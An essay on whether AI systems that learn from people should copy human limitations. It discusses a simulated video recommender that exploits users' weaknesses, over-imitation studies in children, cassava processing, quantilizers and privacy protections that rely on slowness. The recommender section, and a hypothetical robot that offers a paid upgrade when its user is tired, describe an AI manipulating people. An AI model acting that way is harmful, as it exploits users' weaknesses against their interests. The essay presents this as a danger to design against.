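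Answering questions takes attention, and limited attention is one of the causes of the problem. In the first of the two robot studies, one participant preferred to demonstrate without guidance, because knowing what had confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more". If the robot asks ten questions every evening, the woman may start giving whichever answer ends the conversation soonest, and those answers would also be artifacts of her limited attention.

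Railton gives a reason for asking her anyway. He expects that people usually judge their own interests better than others do, because they learn from how things turn out. In his example, Lonnie happens to buy a lemon-lime soda, feels better, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without ever knowing why. But Railton also says people can go through life without recognising some of their most basic interests.

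### Using a person's weaknesses against them

To interpret behaviour and answers correctly, a learner has to know something about how people go wrong. It can also use that knowledge to take advantage of them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. It aims only to get the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that people may enjoy and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. The probability that someone finishes a video is

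exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the person's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the person's weaknesses. The value of watching, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100Δ_R², so the tricks add nothing to it.

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.30. The user would gain 5 units from it and finish it with probability 0.70. A second video has Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.01. The user would lose 5 units from it but finish it with probability 0.85. The service recommends the second video, which makes the user worse off.

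Across 150 simulated users, a video service that knew both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but their average reward was about −2.4. A service that always chose the video they would enjoy most got them to finish about 46%, with an average reward of about +3.

A service given information only about users' tastes did less harm at first, but it gradually learned their weaknesses from which videos they finished, and users' reward fell. One given information only about their weaknesses at first exploited those weaknesses as fully as it could, then did less harm as it learned their tastes. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of weaknesses is more dangerous than knowledge of values, and that machines should learn values directly instead of learning people's biases and using them to infer values from behaviour.

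The advice is hard to follow completely. A learner that knows nothing about fatigue or false beliefs will misinterpret what people tell it as well as what they do. The simulation also suggests that withholding this knowledge only delays the harm if the service aims to keep people watching. With full knowledge of people's tastes, the service could leave them better or worse off, depending on its aim.

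The household robot may learn that the woman agrees to almost anything after nine in the evening. It could then give less weight to an answer she gives at ten, or it could wait until ten to offer her a paid upgrade. A designer could let the robot's model of her weaknesses affect how it interprets her answers but not when or how it asks. But that rule would also stop the robot from saving an important question for the morning, so the rule would need an exception for timing that makes her answers more reliable.

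## Reasons to copy a limitation anyway

A person who answers a robot's questions honestly may still not know why she does something. If she learned a recipe from her mother, she may be unable to say whether a tedious step matters or only made up for a poor stove. The robot then has to decide whether to copy a step she can't explain. Young children often face the same decision, and they usually copy the step even when they can see that it does nothing towards the goal, a tendency called over-imitation.

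### Useless steps on a transparent box

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary with 16 children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries. Each watched a person get a reward out of a box. She first removed a bolt on the top and pushed a stick into the hole beneath it, where the stick only hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward. Only the actions at the front were necessary. There were two versions of the box, one opaque and one with clear walls through which the stick could be seen hitting the barrier.

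The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless hole.

| Who, and which box came first | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box used the top hole when they couldn't tell whether it mattered, and mostly stopped when they could. They may have learned only where to poke, since chimpanzees readily poke sticks into holes. The children used the top hole on both boxes.

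In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. So in the main study, she told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room. She had stayed with the chimpanzees, so the children were probably under less pressure to copy than the chimpanzees were. However, the children had watched three demonstrations before their first try, which may have suggested that every step was deliberate. In an earlier study, three-year-olds left out a useless action after the demonstrator said "Oops".

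Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children out of copying pointless steps. An adult took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers for 63 children aged three to five, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather. He praised the children when they identified these steps as silly. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, adding a pointless step, and left the child alone to get it out however they liked. Depending on the object, the odds of a child performing the pointless step were 5 to 147 times the odds for children who had not watched him. Children who had done best in the training copied just as often as the rest.

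When the experiment seemed to be over, the adult pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying reliably declined for only one of the three objects, and even then it was about four times as common as among children who had never watched him. Lyons and his colleagues also warned another 29 children that the adult might do something "silly and extra", and told them not to copy it. This made no reliable difference, although a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed in so small a group.

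The children did not copy every detail. When the adult turned a basket by an awkward handle, 78% of the children who copied this useless turn found an easier way to do it. A robot can likewise keep an unexplained step in a recipe but carry it out in whatever way suits its own hands.

### Why people copy them

Lyons and colleagues think children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be necessary for making an unfamiliar object work. To test this, they built an object in two halves, and an adult performed a pointless action on one half and took a toy turtle out of the other. Children often copied the pointless action when a connector joined the halves. Without the connector, they performed it about as rarely as children who had not watched the adult. If they had copied only to please the adult or join in a game, the connector should not have mattered.

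A second explanation is that children are learning a norm for how something is supposed to be done. If so, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out, they should expect everyone to do it that way and regard leaving out a step as a mistake. Children do seem to expect this. In *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues describe children who objected when a puppet skipped a useless step, sometimes even after the puppet had reached its goal. They objected more when the experimenter had presented the actions as a convention. But children copied less when the useless step made the experimenter lose a valuable item, so other considerations could outweigh the norm.

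Other findings also suggest that children don't copy useless steps because they mistakenly think the steps work. When researchers asked five-year-olds why they would perform a useless step, many did not know, although they could explain the necessary one. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, which used familiar objects, 62% of children copied at least one unnecessary step, and older children copied more. Children who had copied a step later rated it as sillier than children who hadn't. They may have noticed the silliness only by doing the step, but they evidently did not end up thinking that it worked.

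The third explanation is affiliation: children copy to be like the demonstrator or to get on with her. In one study, children watched one adult use unnecessary steps and another leave them out, then copied whichever adult stayed in the room. Affiliation may also explain a change with age. Some head-touch studies found that 14-month-olds copied selectively, but Gellén and Buttelmann found that this selectivity disappeared during the second year. Older toddlers copied an adult's odd method even when she had used it only because of a physical constraint, and they looked at her as they did so, perhaps to check that she had noticed.

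Affiliation explains less well why visitors to Edinburgh Zoo copied useless steps. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a transparent puzzle box placed among the zoo's games for visitors. A researcher posing as a visitor opened the box, using some unnecessary steps, while a real visitor was nearby, and then moved out of sight. Of the 100 visitors who saw her and then opened the box, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 visitors who had not seen her performed any of them. Adults copied about as much as children. None of the visitors knew they were in an experiment, and they had no reason to please a stranger who had left. But moving a bolt on a puzzle is also part of the fun, and a few extra seconds matter little on a day out.

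*I wanna be like you* (2025) looked for a link between affiliation and over-imitation in 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months and found none. It measured affiliation by whether infants preferred a human to a robot, which may be a poor guide to how much they wanted to get on with the particular adult in front of them.

What a child already knows about an object also affects how faithfully the child copies. Wang and Meltzoff tested 210 four-year-olds in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* (2020). How faithfully the children copied depended on whether they had handled the objects beforehand, but not on whether the adult smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly. In another study that Hoehl and colleagues review, five-year-olds who had first seen the efficient method rarely adopted useless steps that a second adult showed them later.

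Children also consider whose habits are worth learning. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed three-year-olds one woman who cut paper with scissors and ate with a fork, and another who cut a banana with scissors and combed her hair with a fork. Each woman then built a tower in a slightly different way. Of the 33 children who clearly followed one of them, 26 followed the conventional woman. This is what we would expect if children copy to learn norms, though they may just have thought her more competent.

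Hoehl and colleagues conclude that all three motives contribute and that their relative importance depends on the situation. Methods vary too much to support a more precise conclusion. For instance, children in one study dropped the useless steps once the experiment was officially over, unlike those who checked on the turtles. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, add that many studies give the same score to a child who taps a box once and a child who taps it five times. Such a score is a poor test of norm learning, because the number and order of actions often matter in real customs.

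A robot has reason to learn norms, even though it has no use for a mistaken belief about causes and doesn't need to copy people to be liked. If a family always sets an empty place at the table for a dead relative, a robot that removes the plate as useless has failed to learn what the family wants.

### Steps that prevent harm nobody notices

An unexplained step may also have a practical purpose that the people who follow it don't know. Joseph Henrich, who studies how human culture evolves, argues that a willingness to copy such steps has helped people survive. His best-known example is cassava (manioc), a starchy root he discusses in extracts reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide when eaten. Many Amazonian farmers still prefer them, partly because they yield more, according to *Reliance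 Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*.

Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. This work takes about a quarter of their day.

Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the purpose of processing cassava is to remove the bitter taste. She finds a quicker way to do this, which leaves her more time for her children. Her family feels well for years, then develops symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning, which can include a swollen thyroid and paralysed legs. She would find it hard to connect the illness with a change she made so long ago. She described her goal incompletely, like the robot that put the painted cup in the dishwasher.

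Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that Tukanoan cooks are relying on faith. They argue that anyone can notice the effects of the laborious early steps, which make the cassava less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. The final step is only waiting. They asked Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich had used, whether the wait affected the taste. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, both of which Tukanoans prefer. Mercier and Morin admit that people might have acquired this preference by growing up with the bread.

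Their argument is persuasive about the waiting but less so about the grating and washing. Henrich says that boiling alone would reduce the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. If so, a cook who cared only about what she could notice would just boil the roots. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how well boiling works.

A reader commenting on the essay added a case from the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Farmers had sold their processed cassava at unusually high prices, come home hungry and eaten roots straight from the fields. Rosling wrote that everyone had always known the roots needed three days of processing. Mercier answered that this was a different population and probably a case of acute poisoning, which people can more easily trace to its cause.

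If Mercier and Morin are right, the cooks can explain the wait, and a robot could ask them. But a robot that skipped the wait without asking would still do harm by making bread that nobody liked.

Henrich also describes a custom that might stop working if people understood it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador decided where to look for caribou by heating a shoulder bone and reading the cracks as a map. The cracks were probably close to random, and Henrich raises the possibility that this kept the hunters from repeatedly returning to places the caribou had learned to avoid. If so, a robot that replaced the bone with a forecast based on recent sightings might make the hunters predictable again.

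The age of a custom is limited evidence that it is useful. The University of Notre Dame essay argues that cultural evolution favours practices that help people survive and reproduce, and that these practices need not be moral, truthful, pleasant or efficient. A useless custom can also last because it does little harm.

### How likely a hidden purpose has to be

Suppose that a step costs c, and that skipping it would cause a loss of L with probability q. The learner should keep the step if

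q × L > c

In the earlier example, c is 1 for washing the painted cup by hand and L is 50 for ruining it, so the learner should keep the step whenever q is above 1/50, or 2%. Even if the robot were 97% sure that the cup was dishwasher-safe, it should wash the cup by hand this evening.

The threshold rises if the robot will wash the cup repeatedly. If it will wash the cup 20 more times and never learn anything new about it, hand-washing will take 20 units in total, so the threshold becomes 20/50, or 40%. This is a good reason to find out whether the cup needs hand-washing, for example by asking the woman or looking for a maker's mark under the cup.

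The loss also depends on how soon someone would notice the harm. If the robot stops soaking the roasting tin and it comes out dirty, the robot can go back to soaking it the next day, so L is one dirty tin. With cassava, the family might eat badly processed food for years before anyone suspected a problem. A step that prevents slow or permanent damage is therefore worth keeping even when q is much lower.

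The robot can estimate q from how long the step has survived. Suppose that 5% of tedious steps have a hidden purpose, and that people keep a step for generations with probability 0.9 if it has a purpose and 0.3 if it doesn't. The probability that a step kept for generations has a purpose is then 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.285), or about 14%, well above 2%.

Carrying one plate at a time has no such history, and the woman's sling explains why she does it. Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance that the plates are heirlooms she never stacks, in which case stacking them would lose 50 units. The expected loss from stacking is 0.5 units. If carrying the plates singly would lose 5 units in extra time, the robot should carry a stack.

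The rule is easy to abuse because anyone can imagine a loss large enough to justify a step. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing a million units would justify keeping a step with c = 9. The estimates therefore need some support, such as known hazards of the same kind. Keeping a step can also do unnoticed harm, which should be included in c.

### Being predictable

A machine may have reason to keep a human limitation even when it knows the limitation has no hidden purpose. One reason is that other people plan around it. On a shared road, for example, drivers leave a gap that is safe if the car in front brakes as people usually do.

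Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², she needs a gap of about 10.5 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car in front is automated and brakes twice as hard, she needs about 24.5 metres. With a gap of 15 metres, she stops safely in the first case and crashes in the second. An automated car that notices a hazard earlier than a person would can often use the extra time to brake gently, but it should still brake hard if a child runs into the road.

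The household robot has a similar reason to keep to the woman's pace while she is in the room. Matching human speed can also make a contest fairer, which is why DeepMind capped how fast AlphaStar could act against human players.

A machine can be predictable without copying people. In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. Predictable movement is what an observer expects when she knows the robot's goal, while legible movement lets her work out the goal early. A robot might swing its arm wide to show which of two close bottles it is reaching for, although a person reaching efficiently would not. People can also get used to machines. If drivers expected automated cars to brake hard, they could leave larger gaps, and there would be less reason for the cars to imitate human braking.

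### Staying within what people do

Designers cannot list everything that might go wrong when a machine pursues a goal in a way that no person has tried. Ordinary human behaviour has at least had a long trial. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to use this, which she called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions that people might take by how well they serve the machine's goal, keeps the best fraction f, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often people take it:

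P(a) = B(a) / f if a is in the best fraction f, and 0 otherwise

B(a) is the probability that a person would take action a, and P(a) is the probability that the machine takes it. If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action's share, the machine counts only part of that share. When f is 1, the machine imitates people. As f gets smaller, it comes closer to always taking the action it rates highest.

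No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it is among people. The machine's expected harm is therefore at most 1/f times the human average:

expected harm of the machine ≤ (1/f) × expected harm of a person

Suppose that people who clear a table cause an average of 0.05 units of damage an evening. If f is 0.1, the robot causes at most 0.5 units on average, and if f is 0.01, it causes at most 5. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what kind of damage might occur and the robot's ranking ignores it.

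The guarantee weakens as the robot makes more separate choices. If it makes ten in an evening with f at 0.1, a harmful sequence of actions could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is among people. Applying the method once to a plan for the whole evening keeps the maximum factor at 10, but then the robot needs a good model of how people carry out whole evenings of work.

A quantilizer also keeps the limitations of the people it learns from. If the robot has watched only the woman in the sling, it assigns a probability of zero to carrying a stack of plates and will never do it, however useful that would be. Learning from many people would solve this but would not remove harmful habits they all share. The guarantee also assumes that an action does as much harm when a machine takes it as when a person does. That assumption fails for actions that are harmless only because people do them slowly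 or rarely.

### Protections that depend on slowness

Searching public records is one such action. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of a man's criminal record. Much of the information in such summaries was already public, but in files scattered among courthouses and police stations. The US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold the summary, because collecting the information in one place would invade the man's privacy in a way that the separate files did not. The Court described this as a privacy interest in "practical obscurity".

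If a clerk needed half an hour at each of 3,000 county courthouses, searching for one person would take 1,500 hours, and few people would pay for that out of curiosity. A program that does the search in seconds follows the same access rules as the clerk, but it removes the unwritten privacy protection that the slow search provided.

Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in 2012 in *United States v. Jones*, where police had used a GPS tracker to follow a car for four weeks. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following a car for that long would have required a team of officers, so the police would have done it only in unusually important investigations.

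Slowness also gives people time to notice mistakes. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital made about four million trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $400 million. Traders placing orders by hand could have made the same kind of mistake, but they could not have repeated it so many times before someone stopped them.

### What keeping a limit costs

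Slowness can also lead to deaths. According to a long-standing estimate in cardiac arrest guidelines, each minute before an electric shock to the heart lowers the chance of survival by 7 to 10% if the patient gets no CPR. A system that sends out ambulances should not wait two minutes just because a human dispatcher would have needed that long.

Slow record searches also hinder people with good reasons to search, such as someone trying to prove that a court dismissed an old charge against her. The protection is unequal too, since a rich company could always pay for the 1,500 hours.

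A rule can often protect the same interest better than a copied limitation. A court can seal old records, which also keeps out the rich company. A trading firm can set a loss limit that automatically stops its software but otherwise lets it run fast. The household robot's designer can tell it to move slowly near people, stop on command and hurry if a pan catches fire. People can read such rules, object to them and add exceptions. A robot that had only copied the woman's slowness would also be slow during the fire, and it would lose that slowness as soon as an engineer retimed its training data.

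But a rule covers only the harms its drafters thought of, and it can take years to arrive. The police in *Carpenter v. United States* obtained a suspect's phone-location records in 2011, and the Supreme Court did not decide until 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of such records. Where slowness still protects people, it is safer to have the rule in force before removing the slowness, unless the delay itself is doing serious harm.
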